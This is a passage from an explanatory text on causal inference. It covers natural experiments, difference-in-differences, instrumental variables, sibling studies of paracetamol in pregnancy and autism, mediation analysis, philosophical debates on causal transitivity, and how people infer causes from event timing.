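This comparison is much stronger than the one at Broad Street because both groups went through the epidemic at the same time. Flight from the city or a change in the weather would have affected both. The main assumption is that customers of the two companies had similar risks apart from their water. That is plausible in the mixed districts, where owners had usually chosen a supplier years earlier, before anyone knew that one company would move its intake.

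The figures in the table cover all the houses each company supplied, including those outside the mixed districts, because Snow had no count of each company's houses in the mixed districts alone. Some of the gap between the companies could therefore reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

### Difference-in-differences

Comparing changes over time can remove differences between neighbourhoods, as long as those differences are stable. Suppose a council installs better pumps in one street, and floods there fall from 20 a year to 14. In a similar street without new pumps, floods fall from 18 to 15. The difference-in-differences estimate is:

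effect = (14 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −3

Without the new pumps, floods on the first street would probably have fallen by three, as they did on the second street. The first street would then have had 17 floods, but it had 14.

This requires parallel trends, meaning that flooding on the two streets would have changed by the same amount if neither had received new pumps. The assumption would fail if the council chose the first street because it had just had an unusually bad year, since regression to the mean would have made floods there fall more than on the second street even without the pumps. The new pumps also mustn't drain their water into the second street.

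Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. Floods in the second street fell by three, or one sixth. If floods in the first street would also have fallen by one sixth, to 16.7, the estimated effect is −2.7. The two scales give similar estimates here, but the gap can be large when the groups start far apart.

Snow made an early argument of this kind in 1854, in a passage that Michigan State University reproduces. He noted that districts supplied by Lambeth had fewer cholera deaths than those supplied by Southwark & Vauxhall, "a difference which did not exist in 1849", before Lambeth moved its intake. In 1849 Lambeth drew its water closer to the main sewers, and its districts had the higher death rate.

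In Snow's district totals, cholera deaths rose 9%, from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854, where Southwark & Vauxhall was the only water supplier. In districts that Lambeth also supplied, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. A 9% rise there would have meant about 4,245 deaths, so the actual number was roughly 40% lower than expected. This understates the benefit to Lambeth's customers, because many houses in these districts still got their water from Southwark & Vauxhall.

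### Instrumental variables

Sometimes chance partly determines who receives a treatment. Suppose a job-training programme has too few places and holds a lottery. 50% of the winners take the training, and 20% of the losers find it elsewhere. A year later, 43% of the winners have jobs, compared with 40% of the losers. The lottery has raised uptake by 30 percentage points and employment by 3.

Comparing people who trained with people who didn't would bring back confounding. An instrumental variable avoids this. It is something that changes who receives the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Here it is the lottery, and the estimate is:

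effect on those it moved = change in outcome / change in uptake = 3 / 0.30 = 10 points

Out of every 100 people, 20 would train whether they won or lost, and 50 would not train either way. If the lottery affects employment only through training, winning makes no difference to whether these 70 have jobs. So all three extra jobs must have gone to the other 30, whose chance of having a job rose by 10 percentage points.

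The calculation depends on four conditions:

- The lottery is fair, so winners and losers have the same prospects beforehand.
- Winning changes how many people train.
- Winning affects employment only through training.
- Nobody trains because they lost but would have refused if they had won.

Data can confirm the second condition and give some evidence about the first, but the third usually has to be judged. If winners also received a bus pass that helped one in 100 of them find work, only two of the three extra jobs would come from training. The true effect would be 6.7 points, 3.3 lower than the estimate. Dividing by a small change in uptake magnifies such errors. If the lottery had raised uptake by only 3 points, the same bus pass would add 33 points to the estimate.

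The method can also correct the estimate from a trial in which people don't follow their assignments. In the earlier experiment, the forgetful helper switched off the pump on only 0.6 of the assigned days, and the difference in flooding was 21.6 points. Dividing 21.6 by 0.6 gives the full effect of 36 points.

The 10 points apply only to people whose decision to train depended on the lottery. The effect may be larger or smaller for those who would have trained anyway, and the lottery gives no information about its size.

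### Cut-off designs

A rule with a sharp threshold can also create a natural experiment. Suppose a council gives a free pump to every house less than 10 metres above the river. Low houses flood more often, so comparing all houses with and without free pumps could make the pumps look harmful. But houses at 9.9 and 10.1 metres would have almost the same risk of flooding without a pump. If 12% of the houses just below the line flood in a year, compared with 20% of those just above it, the free pumps reduce flooding there by 8 percentage points. Statisticians call this comparison at the threshold a regression discontinuity design.

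The design assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the threshold and that owners can't choose which side their houses fall on. If many houses are recorded at 9.9 metres and hardly any at 10.1, some owners have probably influenced the surveyor. Even a sound estimate applies only to houses near the threshold, so it doesn't show what the pump would do for a house at two metres.

### Effects that come before their causes

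A treatment can't change anything that happened before people received it or knew it was coming. If a method shows an effect on those earlier outcomes, as the survey comparisons did in the placebo test of job training, the result reflects some other difference between the groups.

The economist Jesse Rothstein applied the same kind of test to value-added models, which use pupils' test scores to estimate how much each teacher contributes to their learning. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. But *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2010) reports that in data from North Carolina, three widely used kinds of model showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains.

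The likely reason is that schools don't assign pupils to classes at random. If a school gives one fifth-grade teacher the pupils who improved most in fourth grade, that teacher will be associated with their earlier improvement. Some of that improvement will have been luck, so the pupils may improve less in fifth grade, which would make the teacher look worse than they are.

Goldhaber and Chaplin, in *Assessing the Rothstein Falsification Test*, reply that failing the test is not definitive evidence of bias. Suppose a school assigns pupils to fifth-grade classes solely by their fourth-grade scores. Fifth-grade teachers will then be associated with their pupils' gains in fourth grade. But a model that compares pupils with the same fourth-grade scores can still estimate the teachers' effects correctly, because it holds constant what determined the classes. Failing the test shows that schools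 sort pupils, but whether the sorting biases a model's estimates depends on whether the model includes everything the schools used to sort them.

#### The limits of checking earlier trends

Researchers who use difference-in-differences usually check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the treatment. A clear difference in trends is a serious warning, unless people were already reacting to news of the treatment. Similar trends are reassuring, but less than they may seem.

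Parallel trends in the past don't guarantee parallel trends later. If the council also cleared the drains in the first street the same week it installed the pumps, the earlier records would not show the problem.

The test can also miss a difference large enough to matter. Suppose floods were already falling faster in the first street than in the second, by one a year, and the before and after figures are three years apart. This difference alone would produce the estimate of −3. If its standard error, calculated from the earlier records, is 0.6 a year, the usual test would miss it 62% of the time.

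Publishing only the studies that pass a test for similar trends before treatment can make the bias worse. If floods in the treated street are already falling faster than in the comparison street, a study is more likely to pass when the last count before treatment happens to be high, because this hides the decline. The same high count then exaggerates the fall after treatment. It is better to report how large a difference in trends is consistent with the earlier data, and whether a difference of that size would overturn the result.

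### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

Doctors often recommend paracetamol (acetaminophen, or Tylenol) for pain and fever in pregnancy. Several studies have found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took it while pregnant. In September 2025 President Trump advised pregnant women to avoid the drug because of this link. Researchers usually exclude pregnant women from drug trials, so nearly all the evidence comes from observational studies.

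Mothers who take paracetamol differ from those who don't, and a small difference is enough to produce a weak association between the drug and autism. Suppose 10% of families have an inherited tendency that raises a child's chance of autism from 1% to 3%. Mothers in these families take paracetamol in 60% of pregnancies, and other mothers in 50%. Even if the drug has no effect, 1.24% of exposed children and 1.16% of unexposed children will have autism, a ratio of 1.06.

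#### Comparing siblings

Researchers can deal with this by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not the other. Siblings share much of their genetic inheritance and usually a home. In the example above, two children in the same family have the same chance of autism, either 1% or 3%, so the comparison correctly gives a ratio of 1.

The largest study, by Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024), used records of 2.48 million Swedish births. Three studies published in 2026 made the same kind of comparison elsewhere. The table gives the rate of autism among exposed children relative to unexposed children.

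| Country | All families | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2024) | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Taiwan (March 2026) | Above 1 | No association |
| Denmark (April 2026) | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Hong Kong (June 2026) | Above 1 | 1.00 |

In Sweden, Taiwan and Hong Kong, the association disappeared when researchers compared siblings. In Denmark it didn't shrink, but Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reports that neither Danish figure was statistically significant. The Hong Kong sibling estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.11, according to epocrates' *Another study challenges autism, ADHD concerns tied to prenatal acetaminophen* (2026).

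A sibling comparison doesn't remove differences between pregnancies. For example, a mother may take paracetamol in only one pregnancy because she had a fever. If fever raised the risk of autism, the drug would look harmful in the comparison, so fever can't easily explain why the association disappears.

#### Negative controls

The Hong Kong study also used a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. Paracetamol that mothers took before pregnancy should not affect the child, but it was associated with a 12% higher rate of autism and a 24% higher rate of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Differences between families can therefore produce associations larger than the 5% found in Sweden.

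This control isn't perfect, because women who take paracetamol before pregnancy are probably more likely to take it during pregnancy. A real effect of use during pregnancy could therefore produce an association with earlier use too. That association would normally be weaker, though, because many of the women who took it before pregnancy would have stopped.

Fathers can provide another negative control, since a drug that a father takes during the pregnancy doesn't reach the fetus. *Antidepressant Use During Pregnancy and Birth Outcomes* (2026) used this test on 2.1 million deliveries in Norway and Sweden. The father's use was associated with premature birth but not with most other outcomes. This suggests that the couple's shared circumstances explain part of any link between antidepressants and premature birth. The test can't detect confounding by the mother's own depression, which the father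 doesn't share.

#### The contradictory results from Taiwan

The Taiwanese researchers, who had data on two million births, also separated two-child families in which only the older child was exposed from those in which only the younger was. epocrates reports that exposure was associated with 1.75 times the rate of autism when only the older child was exposed, but 0.74 times the rate when only the younger was, which would mean that the drug protected against autism.

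In *Why Tylenol Is (Still) Fine to Take During Pregnancy*, Oster considers it implausible that paracetamol harms first children and protects second ones. The ratios didn't rise with the amount taken, and the Swedish study found the opposite pattern, with a positive association only for later children. Oster suggests that after a first child's diagnosis, a mother may wonder whether paracetamol was responsible and avoid it in her next pregnancy. Mothers with a family tendency to autism would then be more likely to have taken it only the first time. Neither Oster nor the researchers could test this explanation with the Taiwanese data.

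A simpler possibility is that older children were more likely to receive a diagnosis, whatever their mothers took. In families where only the older child was exposed, exposure and birth order are the same thing, so no adjustment can separate them. Suppose the drug multiplies the rate of autism by e and being the older child multiplies it by b. Then:

e × b = 1.75

e / b = 0.74

This gives b = 1.54 and e = 1.14. The 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 0.93 to 1.39, so the two results together are compatible with no effect of the drug. The calculation assumes that birth order matters equally in both kinds of family, which may not be true if mothers respond to a first child's diagnosis, as Oster suggests.

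The researchers were more cautious, saying that the divergence undermines the sibling design and prevents firm conclusions (Drug Topics, 2026). That is fair for either half of the Taiwanese data alone, but analyzing both kinds of family together is more reliable because it can adjust for birth order.

#### Other objections to sibling comparisons

Critics have also argued that sibling studies use only a small part of the data, because families in which both children had the same exposure contribute little. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* (2026) replies that the Swedish sibling analysis still had more than 31,000 participants.

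Another criticism is that comparing siblings could hide paracetamol's effect if the drug acts through a process that siblings share, such as oxidative stress in the mother's body. But the comparison would remove the effect completely only if taking the drug in one pregnancy affected the child of the other pregnancy just as much, which is unlikely for a short course of a painkiller.

Poor records are a more serious problem. The Swedish records showed paracetamol use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, while other studies found about 50%. The studies from Denmark, Hong Kong and Taiwan relied on prescription records, which miss any paracetamol bought without a prescription. Many children in the "unexposed" groups must therefore have been exposed, which would make any real effect look smaller.

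Suppose that paracetamol raises the rate of autism by 10% and that half of all mothers take it during pregnancy, but the records show only 7.5%. About 46% of the children recorded as unexposed would then have been exposed, and the measured autism ratio across all families would fall from 1.10 to 1.05. Mothers who take paracetamol in one pregnancy are likely to take it in another. If 80% of the siblings recorded as unexposed were also exposed, the sibling ratio would be only 1.02. Both figures are compatible with the Swedish results even without any confounding.

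According to The Transmitter's *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy does not increase child's chance of having autism*, the Swedish researchers agree that sibling comparisons can magnify some biases, but respond that the difference across all families was so small that unmeasured confounders could easily explain it. The Hong Kong negative control has since strengthened their case by showing an association where the drug should have had no effect.

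#### Reviews of the evidence

*Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, 2026) combined the sibling studies available in September 2025 and found an odds ratio for autism of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.03). This adds little to the Swedish study, which supplied 97% of the weight. The only other study, from Japan, had an odds ratio of 0.86 and a much wider interval. Combining all the studies that adjusted for differences between mothers gave an odds ratio of 1.08 (0.95 to 1.22).

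The studies from Taiwan, Denmark and Hong Kong came later, so they are more useful as independent checks. Brian Lee and Viktor Ahlqvist wrote in a commentary on the Hong Kong study that an effect on autism or ADHD is unlikely, according to CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn't increase risk of child's autism or ADHD*. Both had worked on the Swedish study, so their opinion is not independent. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer review that reached a similar conclusion in October. It found that the apparent risks shrink when researchers exclude lower-quality studies.

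A large effect would be hard to reconcile with these results. An increase of a few percent is harder to rule out, and more studies with the same incomplete records would not settle the question. To do that, researchers would need to record what mothers take during each pregnancy, including what they buy without a prescription, and then compare siblings.

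## From single links to a causal chain

Suppose experiments have shown that voltage drops stop the pump and that stopping the pump floods the cellar. These results don't prove that voltage drops cause floods. Even when voltage drops do cause floods, the effect of the whole chain is usually smaller than the effect of either link.

### Multiplying the effects

A voltage drop raises the chance that the pump stops by 0.6, from 20% to 80%. Stopping the pump raises the chance of a flood by 0.36, from 22% to 58%. In this cellar the voltage affects flooding only through the pump, so we can multiply the two:

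effect of A on C = 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216

Working out the chance of a flood directly gives the same answer:

P(C | do(A)) = 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.508

P(C | do(not A)) = 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.292

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, prove that this product rule holds for chains of any length if every variable has only two values, each variable affects later ones only through the next in line, and no step has a confounder.

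Effects therefore weaken along a chain. Five links with an effect of 0.6 each give an overall effect of 0.08. Even in the cellar, an experiment on the voltage would need about 160 days for an 80% chance of detecting its effect on floods, while an experiment on the pump would need 58. A small study can easily confirm both links but miss the effect of the first event on the last.

Records can show that the conditions for the product rule do not hold. If the voltage still helps to predict floods once we know whether the pump stopped, there must be another route from voltage to flooding or a confounder. Dawid and colleagues caution that passing this test does not guarantee that the conditions hold.

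### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the house also has an electric floodgate, which stays open when the voltage drops. An open gate adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a flood, whether or not the pump is running. The voltage now has three effects to distinguish:

- The total effect is the change in flooding when the voltage drops and everything else responds as usual. Here it is 31.6 points.
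- The direct effect is the change when the voltage drops but the pump behaves as it would have without the drop. This is the 10 points from the gate.
- The indirect effect is the change when the voltage holds steady but the pump behaves as it would have after a drop. This is still 21.6 points.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because the gate adds the same amount every day. Suppose instead that an open gate makes no difference while the pump is running and adds 20 points when the pump has stopped. The direct effect is then 4 points, because without a voltage drop the pump stops on only 20% of days. The indirect effect is 21.6 points and the total is 37.6. The remaining 12 points arise only when the voltage drop both opens the gate and stops the pump, so they can't be assigned to either route alone.

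Two routes can also work against each other. If the gate closed automatically when the voltage dropped, and this prevented floods on 21.6% of days, the voltage would have no overall effect on flooding. Voltage drops would still stop the pump, and stopping the pump would still cause floods.

Knowing how a cause produces its effect helps people decide what to do about it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms* uses the example of unusual weather leading to violent conflict. If heat makes people aggressive, only people in hot places need to worry. If the weather instead drives people to migrate, cities should also expect pressure on their public services.

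### Why randomising the first event is not enough

Randomising the voltage would show how it affects the pump and floods, but not whether it affects floods through the pump. In the earlier cellar example, unrecorded heavy rain stops the pump and causes floods, while the pump makes no difference. Suppose the cellar also has a floodgate that stays open when the voltage drops, raising the chance of a flood by 20 percentage points, and someone sets the voltage each day by tossing a coin.

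| | Pump stops | Floods when the pump stops | Floods when it runs | All floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage drops | 70% | 69% | 40% | 60% |
| Voltage holds steady | 30% | 60% | 31% | 40% |

The voltage changes the pump's chance of stopping by 40 percentage points, and at either voltage floods are about 29 points more common when the pump stops. A standard mediation analysis multiplies these and attributes 0.4 × 0.286, or 11.4 of the 20 points, to the pump. The true figure is zero, because the gate produces the whole effect and the rain produces the association between the pump and floods.

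Mediation analysis usually fits two equations:

B = aA + error₁

C = cA + bB + error₂

The product ab estimates the indirect effect and c the direct one. For these estimates to be correct, several assumptions must hold besides the form of the equations:

- Nothing confounds A and B.
- Nothing confounds A and C.
- Nothing confounds B and C, apart from A and any recorded variables in the analysis.
- No confounder of B and C is itself an effect of A.

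Randomising A secures only the first two conditions, and the last is easy to overlook. For example, a voltage drop could turn off the heating and so freeze a pipe, which then stops the pump and later bursts. An analysis that ignores the frozen pipe leaves the link between the pump stopping and the flood confounded, but one that holds the pipe fixed removes part of the voltage drop's effect.

#### Manipulating the mediator

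Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased. They welcome experiments on mediators, but argue that even these face some threats to validity, to which psychologists had paid little attention.

One such experiment blocks the mediator. The owner fits a battery that keeps the pump running whatever the voltage, then randomises the voltage again. In the original cellar, the voltage's effect on floods falls from 21.6 points to zero, so the voltage must affect floods through the pump. In the cellar with the rain and the gate, the effect stays at 20 points, so the pump plays no part in it.

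The owner could also randomise both the voltage and the pump, creating four groups. Comparing the groups would show whether stopping the pump matters more when the voltage is low, which blocking alone can't show.

Unlike pumps, states of mind are not easy to manipulate separately. A film meant to frighten people may also make them angry, so its effect on their votes doesn't show what fear alone does. It may also frighten only some viewers, and fear might affect the others differently.

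Multiplying average effects from separate experiments can also give the wrong answer for the whole chain. Suppose that in half the houses on a street, every voltage drop stops the pump, but the houses stand too high to flood. The other half flood whenever their pumps stop, but those pumps have backup batteries, so voltage drops never stop them. On average, a voltage drop raises the probability that a pump stops by 0.5, and stopping a pump raises the probability of a flood by 0.5. The product is 0.25, but voltage drops flood none of the houses. Measuring the effect of voltage drops on flooding directly would reveal the error.

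### When causation does not pass along a chain

Philosophers call causation transitive if a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) retells a well-known counterexample to transitivity from a 1995 paper by Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist has to press a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before noon, a dog bites the terrorist's right hand. The terrorist presses the button with the left hand instead, and the bomb explodes.

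The bite caused the terrorist to press with the left hand, and pressing with the left hand caused the explosion. But the bite didn't cause the explosion, which would have happened anyway.

The middle event has three possible values: no press, a right-handed press and a left-handed press. The bite changes a right-handed press to a left-handed one, but the bomb responds only to whether there is a press, so the bite doesn't affect the bomb. This can't happen if all the variables have two values and the first can affect the last only through the chain. Dawid and colleagues prove that in such a chain the first variable affects the last exactly when each one affects the next.

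A chain of causes can also fail to make its first event a cause of its last when the first event affects the last by a second route. In another of Hitchcock's cases, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker, because it also created the danger.

#### Responses to the dog bite

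The philosopher David Lewis made causation transitive by definition. In his original theory, one event causes another if a series of events connects them, none of which would have happened without the one before. By this definition, the dog bite counts as a cause of the explosion.

Lewis had a reason to accept this drawback. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots someone, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, because the victim would have died either way. But the bullet's flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then the supervisor has already held fire. These two steps link the shot to the death, so Lewis could correctly call the shot a cause.

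Hitchcock reaches the same verdict without transitivity, by holding fixed what actually happened on every other route. If we hold fixed that the supervisor did not shoot and remove the trainee's shot, the victim lives. The route from the shot to the death is therefore "active", which makes the shot a cause. The dog bite has only one route to the explosion, so there is nothing else to hold fixed. The bomb still explodes without the bite, so the bite is not a cause.

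This answer depends on which possibilities the model includes. If it includes the possibility that the dog mauled the terrorist too badly to press the button, then the bite, as opposed to a mauling, did help to cause the explosion. Hitchcock accepts this and leaves out of the model any possibilities too remote to take seriously. Two people could therefore disagree about a cause because they have different alternatives in mind, which is a good reason to state the alternative.

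Others keep transitivity by describing the events more precisely. L. A. Paul argues that the bite caused the press to be left-handed, while the explosion happened because there was a press at all, so the two links don't form a chain. Jonathan Schaffer adds a contrast to each cause and effect. The bite caused a left-handed press rather than a right-handed one, but the explosion resulted from a left-handed press rather than no press. On his account, two links can be combined only if their contrasts match.

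The rule alone cannot handle another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022). A switch sends power to either the left or the right bulb in a room. Filipa flips it to the right, Phoebe turns on the power, and the right bulb lights the room. Flipping the switch caused the right bulb to be on rather than off, and the right bulb being on rather than off seems to have caused the room to be light rather than dark. The contrasts match, yet the room would have been light whatever Filipa did. Schaffer has to specify that "off" means off with the left bulb on, in which case the room would not have been dark.

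Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, notes that transitivity is attractive partly because causal relations seem to add together, but concludes that a cause of a cause is only sometimes a cause. For a chain from A to B to C, the competing theories suggest the same practical check, which is whether the change that A makes to B is the change that C responds to. If a voltage drop only slows the pump, and a slow pump can still keep the cellar dry, then experiments on stopping the pump don't show what voltage drops do.

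### Telling a chain from a fork by its delays

When B always happens before C, the order can't show whether B causes C or A causes both, but the lengths of the delays sometimes can, as in the earlier example of a device with three parts. In a chain, where B causes C, a late B tends to make C late too.

In a chain with independent delays, the time from A to B and the time from A to C have a correlation of:

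s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the delays from A to B and from B to C, respectively. If they are equal, the correlation is 0.71. In a fork with independent delays, the correlation is zero. With 12 sequences, a standard test would detect a correlation of 0.71 about three quarters of the time.

This works only if the first delay varies. If B always comes exactly one second after A, then "one second after B" and "two seconds after A" mean the same thing. If the first delay varies much less than the second, the correlation is weak even in a chain. It is only 0.02 when s₁ is 0.01 seconds and s₂ is 0.45. The barometer has this problem because its needle responds to the pressure almost at once, so the storm's timing would be nearly unrelated to the needle's delay even if the needle did cause storms.

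#### Two experiments on delays

Bramley and colleagues, whose model of event order appeared earlier, tested whether people can use this information. In their third experiment, 104 students clicked on one part of a device and watched two others light up, almost always in the same order. They had to decide whether the device was a chain or a fork.

The middle part lit up after an average of one second, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, and the last part after an average of two seconds. In one chain, the last part lit up almost exactly one second after the middle part. In one fork, the last part lit up almost exactly two seconds after the first part. Another chain and another fork had more variable delays. The fifth device was a fork that once lit up in a different order.

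The students ran each device 12 times. They divided 100 points between the two structures after six runs, after all 12, and again after seeing a diagram of the timings. The table shows how many more points they gave the chain when the device really was a chain.

| When they judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| After 6 runs | 10.2 points |
| After 12 runs | 22.2 points |
| After seeing the diagram | 33.8 points |

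People can therefore infer causes from delays alone, but not very well. The fork with the constant two-second delay should have been easy, yet the students did no better than chance on it until they saw the diagram. Bramley and colleagues suggest that people attend to the gap between one event and the next and miss regularities in the overall interval, so anyone investigating a real sequence should plot the times.

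The fourth experiment repeated the task with 60 people online and added four devices with a nearly constant first delay. On the original devices, their average judgments correlated at 0.98 with the students'. When the first delay hardly varied, the online participants became less sure that the regular chain was a chain and more inclined to mistake the regular fork for one. They favoured the chain on three of the four new devices, including one fork. Without useful timing information, people seem to assume that events that happen one after another form a chain.

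The experimenters told participants that the delays varied independently, but in a real cellar they may not. Heavy rain might make the pump fail sooner and the water rise faster. The times of pump failure and flooding would then be correlated even if the pump had no effect on flooding. Before relying on delays, an observer should look for conditions that could speed up both events.

### Sequences that happened only once

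An accident or one person's illness gives no repeated delays to compare. The usual test for a single event is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause, as in the earlier example of Tuesday's flood.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the relevant quantity the probability of necessity. It is the probability that C would not have happened without B, given that both did happen. If nothing confounds B and C, its lower limit is:

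[P(C | B) − P(C | not B)] / P(C | B) = (0.58 − 0.22) / 0.58 = 62%

This matches the earlier figure for a pump whose stopping never prevents a flood. In that case, the 22 days in every 100 that would flood with the pump on are all among the 58 that would flood with it off. But the two groups might not overlap at all. The running pump would then cause the floods on those 22 days, perhaps by pushing water back through a faulty pipe, and switching it off would prevent them. None of the 58 floods with the pump off would have happened without the failure, so the upper limit is 100%.

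The lower limit also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the chance of the outcome with the supposed cause divided by the chance without it. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability above one half that the cause was necessary when there is no confounding. A lower relative risk does not show that the cause was probably unnecessary. A relative risk of 1.5 gives a lower limit of 33%, but the true probability could be much higher if the supposed cause also protects some people.

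#### Evidence that narrows the limits

Facts about the particular day are often the most useful evidence. Suppose the cellar floods only on wet days, which are 60 of every 100. The 58 days and the 22 days must all fall among those 60, so at least 20 days belong to both groups.

| What the owner knows | Probability that the flood needed the pump's failure |
|---|---|
| Only how often floods occur | 62% to 100% |
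| Stopping the pump never prevents a flood | 62% |
| Floods happen only on wet days | 62% to 66% |
| More water came in that day than the pump can remove | 0% |

An engineer who knows how fast the water entered and how fast the pump works may not need frequencies at all.

Combining an experiment with ordinary records can also help. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, half take the drug. Of those who take it, 0.2% die, compared with 2.8% of those who don't.

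The drug must have killed every user who died, even though it looks almost harmless in the trial and beneficial in the records. People who avoid the drug and die make up 1.4% of all patients, which is exactly the share who would die if nobody took it. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it.

Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to make a point, and the conclusion is fragile. If the death rate without the drug were 1.5% instead of 1.4%, the lower limit would fall from 100% to zero. The conclusion also requires that the trial and the records cover the same kinds of patients.

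#### Evidence from the steps in between

Investigators often look for traces of each step between a supposed cause and its effect. Dawid and colleagues show that such evidence may add less than people expect. In their example, a medicine raises the chance that a child is healthy from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, so the probability that the medicine made her healthy is between 50% and 100%. Even if investigators confirmed every step in an endless chain of similar links, the range might narrow only to between 58% and 100%.

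Some steps are much more informative. Suppose Ann could get the medicine only by prescription, and taking it cures any child who would otherwise be ill. Once we know that Ann took it, the probability that the prescription made her healthy is exactly two thirds. There is still a one-third chance that she would have been healthy anyway, and no further evidence about the steps can remove it.

A missing step can rule out a cause. If Ann never took the medicine, the prescription can't have cured her through it. If the cellar pump kept running throughout, the voltage drop wasn't the cause, unless it acted by another route.

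Knowing how the steps work can help even when nobody observed them in the case at hand. In an example from *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014), using the mediator's frequencies narrows the range for the probability of causation from 60–100% to 60–76%. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) adds that using these frequencies never widens the range if the mediator carries the whole effect. If it carries only part, the new upper limit may be higher or lower than the old one, and investigators can use the lower of the two.

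A chain can also fail a test that each of its links passes. Suppose the voltage dropped on Tuesday, the pump stopped and the cellar flooded, and that neither cause ever prevents its effect:

voltage drop needed for the pump's failure: 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%

pump's failure needed for the flood: 0.36 / 0.58 = 62%

voltage drop needed for the flood: 0.75 × 0.62 = 47%

Although each link is more likely than not to hold, the whole chain probably does not. A court that considered the links separately could hold the electricity company responsible for a flood that would probably have happened without the voltage drop.

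#### Backup causes

Sometimes an event plainly causes an outcome that would have happened anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is Patricia, a patient with a terminal disease who dies from an accidental overdose of morphine. The disease would have killed her, so her death did not depend on the overdose. Philosophers call this preemption because the overdose killed her before the disease could.

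One reply is to describe the outcome more precisely and say that Patricia would not have died on that day without the overdose. But a cause can delay an outcome. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chemotherapy weakens a patient called Quentin, who dies of pneumonia in February. Without it, cancer would have killed him in January. The chemotherapy helped cause his death even though it prolonged his life. If the details were slightly different, he would have died at the same moment with or without it.

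Another approach is to trace the physical process from cause to effect. This works well for Patricia, since morphine stopped her breathing and the disease did not. It works badly for the cellar, because a stopped pump only fails to remove water and doesn't push any into the house. Many ordinary causes are similar, such as releasing the catch that holds back a catapult. If causation required a physical process from the pump to the water, stopping the pump could not cause a flood.

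Hitchcock's method of holding other routes fixed handles many cases with backup causes. Suppose the pump stops at 2 a.m. and the cellar floods at 5. At 6 the river bursts its banks and would have flooded the cellar anyway. If we hold fixed that the river had not reached the house by 5, a working pump would have kept the cellar dry at that hour, so the pump's failure caused the flood that occurred.

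The owner's loss is a separate question. If the river would have ruined the same furniture an hour later, a working pump would not have saved it. An investigator should say whether they are trying to explain how the harm happened or to find out how much of it was avoidable.

#### How doctors and courts use timing

Timing can raise or lower the probability that an earlier event was necessary for a later one. In the earlier vaccine example, chance alone would produce 41 cases in the 30 days after vaccination. If the vaccine doubled the risk, there would be 82 cases, half of them due to the vaccine. If all 41 extra cases occurred in the first ten days, when chance would produce about 14, the vaccine would be responsible for 75% of the cases in those ten days and none of the later ones. The date a patient fell ill is useful here because data on many other patients show when the extra risk occurs.

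Doctors who assess suspected drug reactions usually treat timing as necessary but weak evidence. The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire published in 1981, adds two points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug and subtracts one if it began before. A score of two means only a "possible" reaction, and "probable" requires at least five. Stopping and restarting the drug is a small experiment on one person, and the scale adds points if the symptoms improve when the drug is stopped or return when it is restarted. It also adds points if the symptoms have no other likely explanation.

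The American vaccine injury compensation programme presumes that a vaccine caused an injury on its official list if symptoms began within a set period, unless there is evidence of another cause. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination, added to the list in 2017, the period was set at 3 to 42 days. Symptoms that begin sooner fall outside it, because starting too early counts against the vaccine as the cause as much as starting too late.

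For injuries not on the list, a federal appeals court set a stricter test in *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). Claimants must present a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury and a logical sequence of cause and effect in their own case, as well as a suitable interval between vaccination and injury. The presumption for listed injuries is partly a policy choice to compensate people without a long dispute, so an award under it is not a finding that the vaccine probably caused the injury.

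## How people and language models read causes into a sequence

Doctors and courts have rules that limit how much weight they give to timing. Most people judge causes without such rules, and they often rely on the order of events even when they have better evidence.

### When order outweighs better evidence

*The Arrow of Time Through the Causal Lens* (Bechlivanidis, 2015) describes a 2006 experiment in which the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman tested this with a story about a computer virus. Participants learned that the virus was spreading between four connected computers, and that an infected computer might take a long or short time to show it. They watched the virus spread several times, then judged which computers had passed it to which.

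The delays made the order of infections a poor guide to how the computers were connected, so participants should have relied on which computers tended to be infected together. Most instead chose connections that matched the order they had seen, even when, according to Bramley and colleagues, the pattern of infections contradicted those connections.

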